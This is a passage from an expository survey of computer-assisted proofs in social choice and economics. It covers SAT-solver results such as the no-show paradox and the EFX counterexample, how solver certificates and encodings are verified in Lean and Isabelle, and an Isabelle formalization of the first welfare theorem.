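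We can drop an alternative by putting it at the bottom of every ballot, applying the old rule and deleting it from the result. The smaller rule still satisfies unanimity and independence, but it might have a dictator even though the original rule does not. Suppose that dropping b makes voter 1 a dictator. Voter 1 is not a dictator under the original rule, so at some profile voter 1 prefers c to d and society prefers d to c. Now restore b and drop e instead, where e is different from b, c and d. By independence, society still ranks d above c, so voter 1 is not a dictator this time. No other voter is a dictator either. If voter 2 were, then whenever voters 1 and 2 disagreed about two alternatives other than b and e, society would have to agree with voter 1, who dictates when b is dropped, and also with voter 2, which is impossible.

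Tang and Lin drop a voter by making one voter copy another's ballot. This too might produce a dictator, so they take three voters and suppose that every way of making one copy another does so. If the dictator is the same person each time, consider a profile at which the original rule overrules that person on some pair of alternatives. Two of the three voters must agree about the pair, so making one of them copy the other leaves society's ranking of the pair unchanged, and the supposed dictator is still overruled. If the dictators differ, only a few combinations are possible. Tang and Lin rule out some by returning to the first argument and the rest with small profiles, one of which would require society to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

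Tang and Lin proved both lemmas in ordinary prose, without the computer. If they had made a mistake there, the solver's result would hold only for two voters and three alternatives. Endriss (2023) observes in the lecture slides *Automated Reasoning 3* that Tang and Lin concentrated on the induction, but their main influence came from automating the small case.

Tang and Lin used the same plan for Sen's liberal paradox and for the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, a relative of Gibbard–Satterthwaite. When they dropped unanimity and kept only independence, 94 rules remained, few enough to inspect one by one. Two are dictatorships, two always return the reverse of one voter's ranking, and six ignore the ballots and always return the same ranking. Each of the other 84 switches between two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring alternatives. This count can be checked by hand, since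 there are six such pairs of rankings and 14 ways for the choice between them to depend on how two voters rank the neighbours. They then proved by induction that, for any numbers of voters and alternatives, an independent rule must behave in one of these ways on every set of three alternatives. Arrow's theorem follows, because unanimity excludes all of these except dictatorship.

The induction can also be the hard part. Geist and Peters teach the method by showing that, with three voters and three alternatives, no voting rule can both elect the first choice of a majority and give no voter a reason to lie. They easily extend this result to more alternatives, but the only way they know to extend it to more voters is to cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which already implies the result. In other settings the induction step is false, for instance because an impossibility holds only when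 the number of voters is odd.

### Eighty-four impossibilities in a day

In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2011) found that one induction serves for many theorems about extending a ranking of single objects to a ranking of sets of objects. For example, a voter who expects a tie between A and C may need to compare {A, C} with {B} without knowing which of the tied candidates will win.

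Two conditions on a ranking of sets of objects seem hard to reject. Dominance requires that adding an object better than everything in a set improve the set, and that adding one worse than everything in it make the set worse. Independence, which is unrelated to Arrow's condition, requires that if one set is better than another, adding the same new object to both not reverse their order. In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that with six or more objects, no ranking of sets satisfies both conditions, even if ties are allowed. Six objects have 63 non-empty subsets, which can be ranked in about 10⁹⁷ ways. Geist and Endriss's encoding of the problem needs at most 4,005 variables, and a SAT solver confirmed the theorem in about five seconds.

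Their Preservation Theorem replaces the separate lemmas that Tang and Lin had to prove for each result. It covers conditions that can apply to all objects and all sets, but that can require an object to exist only as a member of a set already mentioned. If a ranking of sets satisfies such a condition, it still does after some objects are deleted along with every set containing any of them. Whatever held for all objects and sets still holds for those that remain, and any object required to exist in a remaining set is still there, because that set has lost no members. The restriction is needed because a condition such as "there are at least three objects" can fail after a deletion. So if no ranking satisfies a list of such conditions for six objects, none does for seven or more.

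Because the induction had already been proved, Geist and Endriss could let a program choose which conditions to combine. They took 20 conditions from the literature and considered every subset of them for up to eight objects, which gave nearly 8.4 million problems. At a second each, these would have taken about 100 days. But a contradictory set of conditions remains contradictory when conditions or objects are added, so the program could skip problems that earlier answers had settled, and it finished in about a day. It found 84 minimal impossibilities, meaning that every condition in them is needed and that the contradiction does not arise with fewer objects. Some were already known, and others followed directly from known results. One was obvious, since it combined a taste for uncertainty with an aversion to it. Some of the new impossibilities did not use any form of dominance, which every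 earlier one they knew of had used.

One result concerned a theorem that Walter Bossert, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu published in 2000. They claimed that the min-max ordering is the only one that satisfies four conditions. This ordering compares sets by their worst members and, if those are the same, by their best. In 2003 Ritxar Arlegi pointed out that it violates one of the four conditions, independence. Suppose A is better than B, B than C, and C than D. The ordering ranks {B} above {A, C} because B is better than C. Adding D to both sets makes their worst members the same, so {A, C, D} ranks above {B, D}, reversing the order.

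Arlegi corrected the characterization but did not ask whether anything else satisfied the four original conditions. Geist and Endriss's search showed that nothing does once there are four objects, and they then found a proof by hand:

1. A condition called simple uncertainty aversion puts {B} above {A, C}. Adding D to both, independence makes {B, D} at least as good as {A, C, D}.
2. Simple dominance puts {C, D} above {D}. Adding A to both, independence makes {A, C, D} at least as good as {A, D}.
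3. Simple top monotonicity puts {A, D} above {B, D}, because A is better than B.
4. From steps 2 and 3, {A, C, D} is better than {B, D}, which contradicts step 1.

The proof takes four lines, yet the contradiction had escaped the three economists, their referees and the author of the correction.

### The no-show paradox

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other in pairwise majority votes, and a rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A rule satisfies participation if no voter can get a better result by not voting. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that no rule has both properties when there are at least four alternatives and 25 voters. He also showed that four alternatives were necessary, but left open whether 25 voters were. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, showed that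 with four alternatives such a rule exists for up to 11 voters but not for 12 or more.

Encoding every profile directly was infeasible, because four alternatives have 24 strict rankings and 12 voters can therefore produce 24¹² profiles, or about 4 × 10¹⁶. Brandt and colleagues therefore looked first at rules that depend only on the majority margin between each pair of alternatives. Many profiles have the same margins, so each extra voter multiplied the number of cases by about 1.5 instead of 24. The formula for 15 voters still had 50 million variables and 2 billion clauses. It took six and a half hours to generate and 50 minutes to solve.

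This gave an impossibility for 12 voters, but only for rules of that restricted kind. To remove the restriction, the researchers examined the proof. Its profiles used only 10 of the 24 possible rankings, and every profile contained the same four ballots. So they wrote a new formula that allowed any rule but covered only profiles with these features, and it was also unsatisfiable. Leaving out the other profiles doesn't weaken the result, because a rule that worked for all profiles would also work for these.

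A solver can produce a certificate of unsatisfiability, but certificates are often too long to read. To get a readable proof, Brandt and colleagues extracted a minimal unsatisfiable set, a selection of clauses that cannot all be true together but could be if any one were removed. In Geist and Peters's teaching example, nine of the 12,048 clauses are enough for a contradiction. Brandt and colleagues' proof starts from a profile of ten voters that stays the same if A trades places with D, and B with C, on every ballot, so by symmetry it only needs to consider the cases where A or B wins.

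Suppose two voters with the ranking ABCD join. Joining must not give them a worse result, so A or B still wins. If A wins, suppose two voters with the ranking BDCA then leave. A was their last choice, so A must still win, because otherwise they would have done better not to vote at all. Next, a voter with the ranking ACDB joins. A must win again, because otherwise this voter would have done better to stay away. But C is now the Condorcet winner, which is a contradiction. If B wins after the first two voters join, a few more steps of the same kind also lead to a contradiction. The argument extends to larger elections without a real induction. A rule for up to 20 voters already contains a rule for up to 12, and extra alternatives can go at the bottom of every ballot, where a short lemma shows that they never win.

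For 11 voters the formula was satisfiable, and the solver's assignment was a voting rule. The rule exists only as a table of 1,204,215 patterns of majority margins, with a winner for each. In 99.8% of them the winner agrees with maximin, an established method that elects an alternative whose worst pairwise result is least bad. Unlike maximin, the solver's rule never elects an alternative that loses to every other. A committee of 11 with four options could use the table and be sure that nobody would gain by abstaining, though its members could hardly explain why a particular option had won.

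Peters (2017), in *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox*, used the method to repair a published proof. Sanver and Zwicker had argued in 2009 that under every Condorcet-consistent rule for four or more alternatives and enough voters, somebody can sometimes gain by turning their ballot upside down. Two readers noticed an arithmetical mistake. A number that the proof gives as 38 is really 126 with four alternatives, and more with five, so a later step does not apply. The theorem was true, but the mistake was hard to fix. Peters gave a new proof, with an induction that adds two voters at a time, whose opposite ballots cancel out. Odd and even numbers of voters therefore need separate treatment, and they turn out to have different bounds:

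| What the Condorcet-consistent rule must avoid | A rule exists for | No rule exists for | Earlier proofs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from staying at home, single winner | Up to 11 voters | 12 or more | 25, later 21 |
| The same with tied winners, if voters judge a tie by its best member | Up to 16 | 17 or more | 25 |
| The same with tied winners, if voters judge a tie by its worst member | Up to 13 | 14 or more | 971, five alternatives and an extra condition |
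| Gain from reversing a ballot, odd number of voters | Up to 13 | 15 or more | No proof |
| Gain from reversing a ballot, even number of voters | Up to 22 | 24 or more | 702, in the faulty proof |

The possibility results in the table are for exactly four alternatives, and the impossibilities hold for four or more.

### Where the method runs out

The most obvious limit of SAT solvers is the size of the problems they can solve. Brandt and colleagues could handle only about 16 voters, even after restricting the kind of rule, and Geist and Endriss stopped at eight objects because their solvers ran out of memory.

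Some conditions are also hard to encode. Geist and Endriss could not express neutrality, the requirement that the objects' names make no difference, in a form that their Preservation Theorem covers, so their search missed a known impossibility for four objects that depends on neutrality. Conditions about probabilities are even harder to encode, because a rule that returns lotteries has infinitely many possible outputs at each profile, and true-or-false variables cannot list them all.

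People still have to decide which conditions are worth testing. Pingzhong Tang hoped for programs that would both propose conjectures and settle them. According to Geist and Peters, this has worked for rankings of sets, but in more complex settings researchers usually have to supply the conjectures. Even in the search on rankings of sets, the 20 conditions came from the literature, and people had to pick out the interesting ones from the 84 results.

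### Committees and any number of voters

*On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) abandons SAT solving to avoid the limit on the number of voters. It studies elections for a committee of k seats in which each voter approves of some of the candidates. A group of voters blocks a committee if there is a set of candidates whose share of the seats is no larger than the group's share of the electorate, and every member of the group approves of more candidates in that set than in the committee. A committee is in the core if no group blocks it.

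For example, suppose six voters elect three of five candidates, numbered 1 to 5. One voter approves of 1, 2 and 3, two voters approve of 2 and 4, two approve of 2 and 5, and one approves of 4 and 5. The committee {1, 3, 5} is not in the core. The four voters in the second and third groups are two-thirds of the electorate, so they are entitled to two of the three seats, and all four prefer {2, 5} to {1, 3, 5}. The committee {2, 4, 5} is in the core. Whether every election of this kind has a committee in the core had been an open question since 2017.

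A SAT formula for this problem would cover only one number of voters at a time. Berker and colleagues noticed that the number of voters is irrelevant as long as the proportions stay the same. They described an electorate by the share of voters who approve of each possible set of candidates. Seven candidates have 128 subsets, so 128 numbers that add up to 1 describe every possible electorate, whether it has ten voters or ten million. A committee W is in the core if, for every rival set W′,

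(share of voters who approve of more members of W′ than of W) < (size of W′) / k

The left-hand side is a sum of shares, so this is a linear inequality. To search for an electorate with an empty core, they added yes-or-no variables that choose, for each committee, a rival set that defeats it. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and the rest can be any real number.

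The program found no electorate with an empty core for up to seven candidates, whatever the number of voters or seats. Even in the electorate that comes closest, there is a committee for which every rival set falls short of the support it needs by at least 1/(k(k + 1)) of the electorate, where k is the number of seats. With three seats, that is a twelfth. The smallest of these margins, 1/42, is far larger than the solver's tolerance of 0.0001, so rounding is unlikely to have affected the answer.

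The problem still grows quickly with the number of candidates. With seven candidates and three seats, it has about 2,200 yes-or-no variables, and the program finished within two and a half hours on a laptop. With eight candidates and four seats, it has about 11,000, and the program had not finished after 72 hours. In concurrent work, Dominik Peters studied one particular voting rule to show that the core is never empty with up to 15 candidates or up to eight seats.

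A variant of the program disproved Munagala and Shen's 2024 conjecture that the core coincides with Lindahl priceability. A committee is Lindahl priceable if one can choose prices so that no voter can afford a set of candidates they like better than the committee. The variant found an electorate with four candidates and two seats in which a committee is in the core but no such prices exist. It also showed that no smaller counterexample exists, which people seldom learn when they build one by hand.

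Becker, Greger and Peters have since answered the general question. In May, their *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026) proved that the core is never empty if the voters submit at most seven different ballots. In September, their *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2026) proved that every approval-based committee election has a committee in the core and gave an efficient algorithm for finding one. The September proof uses linear-programming duality, which uses a second problem to bound the best solution to the first. Berker and colleagues had already used duality to settle the question for elections in which all but one of the candidates win a seat.

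### What the proofs add

Two social choice theorists, Chatterjee and Sen (2014), assessed the early results in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* and found the new proofs of old theorems the least interesting part. Several proofs of Arrow's theorem already existed, and some gave more insight than a computer's search. The new results impressed them more, especially Tang and Lin's theorem about independence alone, which they believed nobody could have conjectured without a computer. Standard proofs of Arrow's theorem use unanimity at almost every step, so it had been hard to see how much independence implies without it.

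Chatterjee and Sen's complaint about insight is weaker now, because researchers have since learned to turn a solver's output into proofs that people can read. The 12-voter proof of the no-show paradox is short and uses a symmetry that, as far as Brandt and colleagues know, no earlier proof had used. Chatterjee and Sen also doubted that computers would help with randomization or divisible goods, since these problems are not finite. Within two years, other researchers had used a solver that handles real numbers to prove an impossibility theorem about strategyproof lotteries. Berker and colleagues also use real numbers to represent electorates.

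Chatterjee and Sen thought the value of the approach would depend most on whether the general problem could be reduced to a small case, and later work supports this. Their example came from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that voters may submit any ranking. Theorists would like to know which smaller collections of rankings still force a dictatorship. Chatterjee and Sen used a solver to confirm that no smaller collection does so when there are three alternatives. Theorists already knew of very small collections that force a dictatorship when there are more alternatives, so no induction could start from the three-alternative case.

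## Confirming what a solver reports

When a SAT solver finds a voting rule, anyone can test it against the conditions, but a report that no such rule exists leaves no rule to test. That report can be wrong if the solver has a bug, the formula does not match the conditions, or the induction that extends the result to larger elections fails.

### Bugs in the solver

An easy precaution is to run several solvers. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, used four to confirm the contradiction behind a theorem about lotteries. A certificate gives more assurance, because it records the solver's reasoning in a form that a separate, simpler program can check. Take these four clauses:

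1. p ∨ q
2. p ∨ ¬q
3. ¬p ∨ q
4. ¬p ∨ ¬q

A certificate that no assignment satisfies all four clauses needs only two lines. The first line is the new clause p. To check it, the program sets p to false. Clause 1 then makes q true and clause 2 makes q false, so p must be true. The second line is the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. With p true, clause 3 makes q true and clause 4 makes q false, so the four clauses contradict each other.

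Certificates in DRAT, the usual format, consist mostly of steps like these, sometimes many millions of them. DRAT also lets a solver delete clauses it no longer needs and add certain clauses that do not follow from the others but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A related format, LRAT, lists the earlier clauses that each check uses, such as 1 and 2 for the clause p. The checker then doesn't have to search for them, so it can be simple enough to prove correct in a proof assistant.

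### Bugs in the encoding

A certificate covers only the formula, not the program that wrote it. Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2018), in *Voting with Ties*, point out that even a verified solver can yield an unsound proof if that program has a bug. Such programs can write tens of millions of clauses, far too many to read. The danger is a clause that the conditions do not justify, because it can create a false impossibility. Leaving out a clause cannot do so, because a formula with fewer clauses is easier to satisfy.

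Researchers can test the same program on problems with known answers. Brandl and colleagues reproduced two published impossibility theorems this way, along with the result that suitable rules exist for fewer than four alternatives. Researchers can also publish the program for others to inspect, but neither precaution proves that the formula is right.

Proof assistants can supply that proof in two ways. One is to prove that the formula is satisfiable exactly when a suitable rule exists. In *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022) used Lean to verify an encoding for theorems about spoilers. Their condition requires that if a candidate wins an election and would beat a newcomer head to head, the candidate still wins when the newcomer joins. They proved that, for voting methods that treat all voters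 alike and all candidates alike, this condition conflicts with even quite weak limits on ties.

The other way is to bypass the encoding program by defining the conditions in a proof assistant and deriving each clause from those definitions, so that the kernel checks the clauses too. Researchers then use the original program only to find profiles to look at, so a bug in it cannot lead to a false theorem, though it can waste time.

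### A faulty induction

Induction steps receive less attention because they usually look routine. Eberl's *Verifying Randomised Social Choice* describes one that failed. Random dictatorship picks a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, so every voter must have a single favourite. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong had published a proof that no extension of it to ballots with ties could satisfy four conditions. They proved the case of four voters and four alternatives with an argument about 13 profiles, then extended the result to larger elections in one paragraph.

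Eberl formalized the small case quickly, but the paragraph reducing larger cases to it was flawed. To get a rule for four voters from a rule for more, it adds voters who are indifferent among all the alternatives. The larger rule has to agree with random dictatorship only when every voter has a single favourite, and the added voters have none. The smaller rule therefore need not extend random dictatorship, so the result for the small case may not apply to it. The referees had also missed this. The three researchers published a correction that also requires the rule to ignore voters who are indifferent among all the alternatives. A certificate for the small case could not have exposed the mistake, because the small case was correct.

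### From clauses to a readable proof

The readable proof of the no-show paradox came from a minimal unsatisfiable set, in which every clause is needed for the contradiction. A minimal set need not be the smallest. For example, the clauses p, ¬p, q, ¬q ∨ r and ¬r contain two minimal sets, one with two clauses (p and ¬p) and one with three (the rest). Finding the smallest set is much harder than finding a minimal one, and the smallest may not give the easiest proof. Brandt, Saile and Stricker therefore looked for a set that involved as few profiles as possible.

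Their theorem concerns voting rules that may return several tied winners and ballots that may contain ties. Voters know that a chairman with unknown preferences will break any tie among the winners. They prefer a new set of winners to an old one if every alternative added is at least as good as everything in the old set, every alternative dropped is no better than anything in the new set, and at least one of these comparisons is strict. With three or more voters and three or more alternatives, any rule that treats all voters alike and never elects an alternative when another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone will sometimes give a voter a reason to lie.

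If the rule must also treat all alternatives alike, there is a proof with only two voters and three profiles, which shows how clauses become an argument:

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then B, then C | B, then A, then C |
| 2 | A, then B, then C | B and C tied, then A |
| 3 | A, then B and C tied | B and C tied, then A |

Swapping the two voters and also swapping A with B leaves profile 1 unchanged, so A and B must both win or both lose. C cannot win because both voters prefer B to C, so A and B tie.

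At profile 2, C cannot win either, because voter 1 prefers B to C and voter 2 is indifferent between them. If A won alone, voter 2 could report B, A, C and get the tie from profile 1, which voter 2 prefers. If B won alone, voter 2 at profile 1 could report their ballot from profile 2 and get B alone. So A and B tie again.

At profile 3, B and C are interchangeable, so they both win or both lose. If they both won, with or without A, voter 1 could report A, B, C and get the tie between A and B, which voter 1 prefers. So A wins alone. But then voter 1 at profile 2 could report the ballot from profile 3 and get A alone. This is a contradiction, so no such rule exists.

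The proof applies strategyproofness five times, and each application comes from one clause. The proof of the theorem that allows unequal treatment of alternatives uses 21 profiles and 89 applications. Its first main step, which shows that one alternative cannot win alone at one profile, uses 40 of those applications. Brandt and colleagues used another program to rule out smaller contradictions, and found that any proof of this form that lists every profile separately needs at least 19 profiles. For another theorem in the paper, they showed that nine profiles were necessary, but their written proof lists only five because the others follow by symmetry, as indicated by the phrase "without loss of generality".

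They also checked the 21-profile proof in Isabelle, deriving the clauses from the definitions of the conditions.

### Efficient and strategyproof lotteries

Brandl and colleagues studied rules that return a lottery, which gives each alternative a probability of winning. A ranking does not fully determine how a voter compares lotteries, so one lottery counts as better only if it has a higher expected value for every way of assigning numbers to the alternatives that fits the voter's ranking. A voter who ranks A above B above C prefers a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to equal chances of all three. Whether this voter would prefer a certain win for B to either lottery depends on the numbers. A rule is efficient if no lottery is ever at least as good for all voters, and better for some, than the one it returns. It is strategyproof if no voter can get a better lottery by misreporting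 their ranking.

Random serial dictatorship, a well-known rule, calls the voters in random order, and each keeps only their favourites among the alternatives that remain. It treats all voters and all alternatives alike and is strategyproof, but it is not efficient. Suppose four voters have these preferences:

- Voter 1: A and C tied, then B and D tied
- Voter 2: B and D tied, then A and C tied
- Voter 3: A and D tied, then B, then C
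- Voter 4: B and C tied, then A, then D

The rule gives A and B probability 7/24 each, and C and D 5/24 each. Tossing a coin between A and B would be just as good for voters 1 and 2. Voters 3 and 4 would still have an even chance of getting a favourite and would no longer risk getting their last choice.

The theorem is that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no rule that treats voters alike and alternatives alike is both efficient and strategyproof. The researchers used an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which extends SAT solving to formulas that contain statements about numbers, here linear inequalities between probabilities. Four voters can produce 31,640,625 profiles if ties are allowed. Merging profiles that differ only in the names of voters or alternatives leaves 60,865, which was still too many. So they began with the profile above and added only profiles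 reachable through a few small changes to the ballots. The solver found a contradiction within minutes, and they reduced it to 94 constraints on 47 profiles. Earlier proofs of related results had used between two and 13 profiles.

Eberl wrote Isabelle commands that derived the constraints from the definitions. The commands produced 256 strategyproofness conditions, among other constraints, and Isabelle could then replay the solver's contradiction through its own kernel in about eight seconds. This proved the theorem for four voters and four alternatives, but in a single opaque step.

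To break up the opaque step, Eberl guessed facts that would simplify many conditions at once, such as that an alternative has probability zero at some profile. Because the conditions contradict each other, any guess follows from all of them together. Eberl therefore used the solver to find how few conditions each guess needed, proved those that needed only a few as lemmas, and repeated this until no part of the opaque step remained. The final Isabelle proof has about 400 lines, uses 85 of the 256 conditions and makes no calls to a solver. It also covers the induction. The paper's appendix has a version in ordinary prose, which Brandl and colleagues call readable but tedious to check.

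### Strategyproof rankings

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) studies rules that combine several rankings into one, as a hiring committee might. Each voter wants the result to be close to their own ranking, and the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. The best-known rule, the Kemeny rule, picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots, but voters can manipulate it. If the ballots are ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB, it returns DABC, which differs from the fourth voter's ranking on four pairs. If that voter reports CBDA instead, it returns CDAB, which differs from their true ranking on three.

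The theorem is that every rule has this problem if it treats voters alike and ranks x above y whenever all voters do. It holds for five or more alternatives and any even number of voters, and for four alternatives when the number of voters is a multiple of four. The proof by induction starts from two cases, one with two voters and five alternatives and the other with four voters and four alternatives. The formula for the two-voter case has 227,880 variables and 59,445,060 clauses, and a solver refutes it in less than a minute.

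The refutation is hard to turn into something people can check. The smallest minimal unsatisfiable set that the researchers found for two voters involves roughly 200 profiles. They wrote a program that translates it into more than 20 pages of prose, with over 3,000 applications of strategyproofness. For four voters, the solver's argument involves thousands of profiles, and there is no readable version.

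The main evidence for the theorem is therefore the Isabelle proof that Eberl and Lederer (2026) published under the same title. It derives the clauses from the definitions of the conditions, imports the external solver's certificate for some of the small cases, and proves the induction. This addresses all three ways a solver's report can be wrong. Someone who trusts Isabelle only needs to check that the definitions match the intended conditions.

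### Dividing goods without envy

The open problem that Bei and colleagues recorded with a "sorry" concerns a notion of fairness called EFX (envy-freeness up to any good). Suppose some agents divide a set of indivisible goods and must hand out all of them. Write Xᵢ for agent i's bundle and vᵢ for the value that i places on a bundle. The allocation is EFX if

vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xⱼ without g), for all agents i and j and every good g in Xⱼ.

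In an EFX (envy-free up to any good) allocation, agent i may envy agent j, but taking any single good away from j must end the envy. *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) gave the first example in which no such allocation exists, with three agents and eight goods.

They had expected to prove the opposite. For a fixed number of goods, they wrote a formula with a variable for each agent and pair of bundles, recording which bundle the agent prefers. A satisfying assignment describes preferences under which no allocation is EFX. With six goods, the solver showed in about half a second that no such preferences exist. With seven, it took about 30 hours and produced a 35-gigabyte DRAT certificate, which a separate checker accepted, so an EFX allocation always exists for seven goods.

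The eight-good problem looked hopeless because going from six goods to seven had raised the running time from under a second to more than a day. The researchers examined the seven-good proof and found seven comparisons between bundles that the solver had settled shortly before the end of the proof. They planned to split the eight-good problem into 128 cases, according to how similar comparisons turned out, and began with a few chosen at random. To their surprise, one of these was satisfiable. Three independent programs then checked every possible allocation and confirmed that none was EFX.

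The researchers used Lean to verify the encoding. They proved that the formula, even with the shortcuts they had used to make it smaller, is satisfiable exactly when some preferences admit no EFX allocation. They did most of this without autoformalization. The Lean proof does not cover the C++ program that wrote the formula to a file, and the program that checked the certificate also runs outside Lean. The correctness of the encoding matters for the seven-good theorem, where a mistake in the formula could have gone unnoticed. The counterexample does not depend on the encoding, because anyone can test its preferences directly.

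The revised paper proves both results by hand. Its counterexample has eight goods (two each of types A, B and C, plus x and y) and three agents who each favour one type. At first, each agent values a bundle by the best pair in it. For the agent who favours A, the best pairs are Ay (worth 6), BC (5) and Ax (4), and the others' values follow the same pattern. Apart from renaming, the only EFX allocation gives Ay to the first agent, BCCx to the second and AB to the third.

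The researchers then raise the value of BCx to 7 for the first agent, and do the same with the matching triples for the other agents. If the second agent loses a C, BCx remains, which the first agent prefers to Ay, so the allocation is no longer EFX. The change creates no new EFX allocation. Every such triple contains x, so only one agent can hold theirs. The other two must then have particular pairs, and whoever receives y is still envied after a good is removed from their bundle.

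Which valuations the result covers needs care:

| Valuations | Is there always an EFX allocation? |
|---|---|
| Monotone (extra goods never make a bundle worse) | No, for any n ≥ 3 agents and at least n + 5 goods |
| Submodular (a good adds less to a larger bundle) | No, for the same numbers |
| Weighted coverage (each good covers some needs, and covering a need twice adds nothing) | No, for the same numbers |
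| Additive (a bundle is worth the sum of its goods), three agents | Yes |
| Additive, four agents and up to nine goods | Yes |
| Additive, four or more agents in general | Open |

Additive valuations are a special case of submodular ones, but the counterexample is not additive. The version in Bei and colleagues' library is the additive one, which was still open when Akrami and colleagues revised their paper. This result therefore does not justify replacing the library's "sorry" with a disproof.

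### An atlas of Sen's conditions

In a much smaller project, *Mapping the SAT/UNSAT Frontier of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, Hayashida tries to make every link in such a chain visible. The paper uses a solver to check which of the 32 combinations of five conditions can be satisfied with two voters and four alternatives. The solver finds 30 possible and two impossible. The two impossible combinations share a minimal contradictory set of four conditions. Dropping one of these, the condition that society never ranks two alternatives each above the other, removes the contradiction.

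Lean checks an LRAT certificate of about 437 kilobytes for the formula with all five conditions, which has 50,114 clauses. Lean also checks a direct proof of the impossibility from Sen's conditions that doesn't use the formula. When the solver reports that a rule exists, a separate program checks the rule against the formula, and an auditing program checks that the formula's variables and clauses follow the intended scheme. *An Auditable Possibility Atlas for Social Choice* (2026), a March preprint about the same project, describes the package of commands and file fingerprints that lets others repeat all this.

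Even here, one link has no formal proof. Hayashida explicitly assumes that the Python program's formula matches the Lean definitions. For example, the Lean definition forbids all cycles in society's ranking, while the formula forbids only cycles of three or four alternatives. A Python script confirms that the two conditions are equivalent when there are four alternatives, but Lean has not checked the script. The atlas contains no new theorem, but it lets someone who doubts a result find out whether the certificate, the formula or the reported rule is at fault.

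### Certified proofs that nobody can follow

People use impossibility theorems partly to decide when to stop looking. A committee that wants a strategyproof way to merge rankings can stop once it knows that none exists, and a certified proof is as good for this purpose as a readable one. It may be better, since mistakes survived for a long time in readable proofs of Arrow's theorem. Solvers and simple examples can also show which rules become possible if the committee gives up a condition. Lederer notes that a rule that always returns the same ranking meets every condition except unanimity, and that a dictatorship meets all but equal treatment of voters. The solver also found that suitable rules exist for four alternatives with three or five voters.

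A proof can also explain why a theorem is true, which helps people judge whether it would hold under other assumptions. Lederer asks whether strategyproof rules might exist if voters cared more about the top of the ranking than the bottom. Someone reading a proof that applies strategyproofness 3,000 times can hardly tell which applications depend on counting all pairs equally.

Sometimes a slightly weaker theorem has a much simpler proof. Lederer also shows that no strategyproof rule returns the majority's ranking whenever the majority's preferences form one. A computer proves this for four alternatives and three or four voters, using nearly a hundred profiles. Lederer's hand proof needs nine voters but only 12 profiles, and it fits on about two pages. Most people who cite the theorem will not care whether it starts at three voters or nine, so the weaker version is more useful to them.

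The EFX result is the best evidence that readability is worth the effort. The solver's counterexample was a table of 256 bundles for each of three agents, which was enough to settle the question. Akrami and colleagues then looked for a symmetrical example, and its structure let them calculate a limit on how close to fair an allocation can be guaranteed to be. With submodular valuations, for instance, it is impossible to guarantee that every agent will value their own bundle at more than about 96% of their value for another agent's bundle after a good is removed from it.

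Formalization can help produce a readable proof, as it did for lotteries. Eberl points out that changing an assumption in a paper proof means tedious rechecking, whereas a proof assistant shows the consequences immediately. That works well for a 400-line proof made of small lemmas. An imported certificate has no lemmas to inspect, and finding out what a weaker condition would do means running the solver again.

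## Formalizing games, auctions and markets

Prices, bids and quantities can take infinitely many values, so SAT solvers can settle few questions about markets. Anyone who wanted a machine-checked theorem had to write the proof, and before 2026 only a handful of researchers did. In *Formal Microeconomic Foundations and the First Welfare Theorem* (2018), Kaliszyk and Parsert used Isabelle to prove the first welfare theorem, one of the central theorems of microeconomics. They knew of no earlier attempt to formalize the field.

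### The First Welfare Theorem

Economists often treat the first welfare theorem as the mathematical version of Adam Smith's invisible hand. In the simplest setting, an exchange economy, each consumer i starts with a bundle of goods Eᵢ and can trade at fixed prices p. A bundle x is worth p • x at those prices, and each consumer buys the bundle Xᵢ they like best among those worth no more than Eᵢ. If the chosen bundles add up to no more than the goods available, the prices and bundles form a Walrasian equilibrium. By the theorem, every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning no other way of sharing out the goods would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

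The theorem assumes local non-satiation: however small a change one allows, some change to a consumer's bundle would please them more. In Isabelle this is:

`∀ x∈B. ∀ e>0. ∃ y∈B. norm (y − x) ≤ e ∧ y ≻[P] x`

Here B is the set of possible bundles, `norm (y − x)` is the distance between bundles x and y, and `y ≻[P] x` means that the consumer with preferences P strictly prefers y to x.

The proof supposes that some other feasible allocation X′ makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

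1. Anyone who strictly prefers their bundle in X′ could not have afforded it, or they would have bought it. It must be worth more than Eᵢ.
2. For anyone who is indifferent, the bundle in X′ must be worth at least as much as Eᵢ. If it were worth less, local non-satiation would supply a slightly different bundle that they strictly preferred and could still afford, so Xᵢ would not have been their best choice.
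3. Adding these up, the bundles in X′ are together worth more than all the goods in the economy. But X′ is feasible, so it uses no more of any good than there is, and at positive prices it cannot be worth more. This is a contradiction.

Kaliszyk and Parsert also proved a version with firms, whose shareholders receive the profits. The proof needs one more step, which is that no other production plan would be worth more at the equilibrium prices, because every firm already maximizes its profit at those prices.

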